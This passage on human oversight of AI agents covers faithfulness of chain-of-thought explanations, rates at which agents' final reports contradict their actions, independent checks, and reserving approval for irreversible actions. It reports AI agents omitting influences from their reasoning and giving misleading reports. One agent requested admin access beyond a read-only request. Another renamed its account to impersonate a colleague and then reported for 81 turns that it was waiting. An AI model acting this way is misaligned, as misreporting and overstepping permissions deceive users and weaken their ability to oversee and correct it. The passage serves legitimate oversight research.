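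In a second test, the researchers selected adjustments that went in the wrong direction even though the program's ranking included a better option. Each language model was given 20 of these cases, and the models justified the adjustment in 80–95% of them. They had never seen the scores the program used to rank its options, so any reason they gave for its choice was a guess. The instructions also encouraged them to defend the choice, by asking why the program had made it and implying that it was correct. Asking whether the action fitted the data might have produced more criticism. The adjustments were at most 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000, so none would have endangered the supply.

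An agent built on a language model can describe its own reasoning, but the description may leave out something that influenced it. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 hint-influenced answers from open-weight models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. A shorter account may therefore omit an influence that a reviewer needs to know about.

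*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a broader test of 30 models, run by an automated research system developed at Redwood Research. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) Every model still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. All 30 were also more likely to report a hint that had led them to a wrong answer than to a right one. This is mildly encouraging for operators, who most need to know what influenced an answer when it is wrong.

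The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely reported them. Many newer models also show only a summary of their reasoning, so readers depend on the summary being accurate too. Measurements of faithfulness are also uncertain, since two language models that judged the same reasoning disagreed considerably about how faithful it was. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because it can solve problems in fewer written steps.

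Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training tasks, this was 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier that detected these contradictions flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher, and they may differ in real use.

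If the 0.18% rate held in ordinary work, about one report in 560 would clearly contradict the agent's actions. A user who read 50 reports a day would receive such a report about every 11 working days, and would still have to notice it. By this measure, the reports themselves are becoming highly reliable, which will make it hard for users to stay alert for a false one.

### Requirements, assumptions and independent checks

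Users often care more about getting what they asked for than about how the agent did it. For the pizza order, the requirement could be "The cart contains a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries." When the agent finishes, a separate program could read the cart and display "Two of three items found." This would reveal the error without explaining the agent's steps, but only if the program checked the cart itself. If it relied on the agent's log, and the log wrongly listed all three items, it would report that the order was correct.

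Inside Anthropic, auto mode caught an agent's error by comparing its action with the user's request. The user had asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. That mismatch is enough to show that something is wrong, whatever reason the agent might have given for choosing the role.

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes verification of delegated programming tasks as already moving from the user towards evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps that reproduce a problem. A test is better evidence than a claim that the code works because it checks what the code does. But if the agent also wrote the test, the code and the test may contain the same misunderstanding of the task. Anthropic's guidance for developers recommends instructing an agent to begin its final report with the outcome, followed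 by supporting detail and reasoning.

Requirements are what the user specified, and assumptions are what the agent had to fill in. A user can read "Assumed you do not live in Washington" in a second and correct it using knowledge the agent lacks. The assumption is still an explanation, because it gives part of the reason for the answer, but the user can easily verify it. Arguing for fewer explanations therefore mostly means arguing for selecting the few that a person knows enough to contradict.

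Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. However, two participants worried that a short list meant details were missing, and another could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete. A list also leaves out any assumption that nobody recognised as one.

Users also cannot state every requirement in advance. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but decided that five were enough. Others wanted more food after seeing the menu. A program can confirm that the cart contains fries, but not that the user still wants them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect review by users to remain important even as models improve.

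Automatic checks could still do much of the reading. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that three measures would address most of the failures: independent programs that read this unused evidence, requirements fixed at the start, and repeated checks of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings.

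This is a judgement about what could have worked, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the checks added. A language model made the detailed annotations. They examined only failures, so they could not show how often successful runs also contain apparent contradictions. A checker that stopped all such runs would produce many false alarms.

People who must review an AI's results may benefit more from learning about the system beforehand than from explanations of every item. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on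 the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade too generously, which required knowing its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers recorded what participants wanted and how they felt, but did not compare how many errors each approach found.

### Saving approval for irreversible actions

Reviewers can also read less by letting the agent proceed whenever a mistake would be easy to undo. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and the loss is 10,000 if the damage is permanent but 50 if the user can reverse it. Even a perfect check is then worth 10 for an irreversible action and only 0.05 for a reversible one, so it is almost never worthwhile to read the agent's reason for a reversible action.

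Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would make about four approval requests instead of 500 if it asked only about irreversible actions. People are much more likely to read four requests a day properly. However, the estimate came from a language model with a limited view of the customers' systems, and some actions that look reversible may have consequences elsewhere.

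Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time and being able to restore everything it affected. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A full trace is useful in these cases because someone has to find the plan or policy before changing it.

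In another reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name. A user reading the log of 201 events might easily have missed the name change. A request to approve the new name would have shown the user that change alone, before it took effect.
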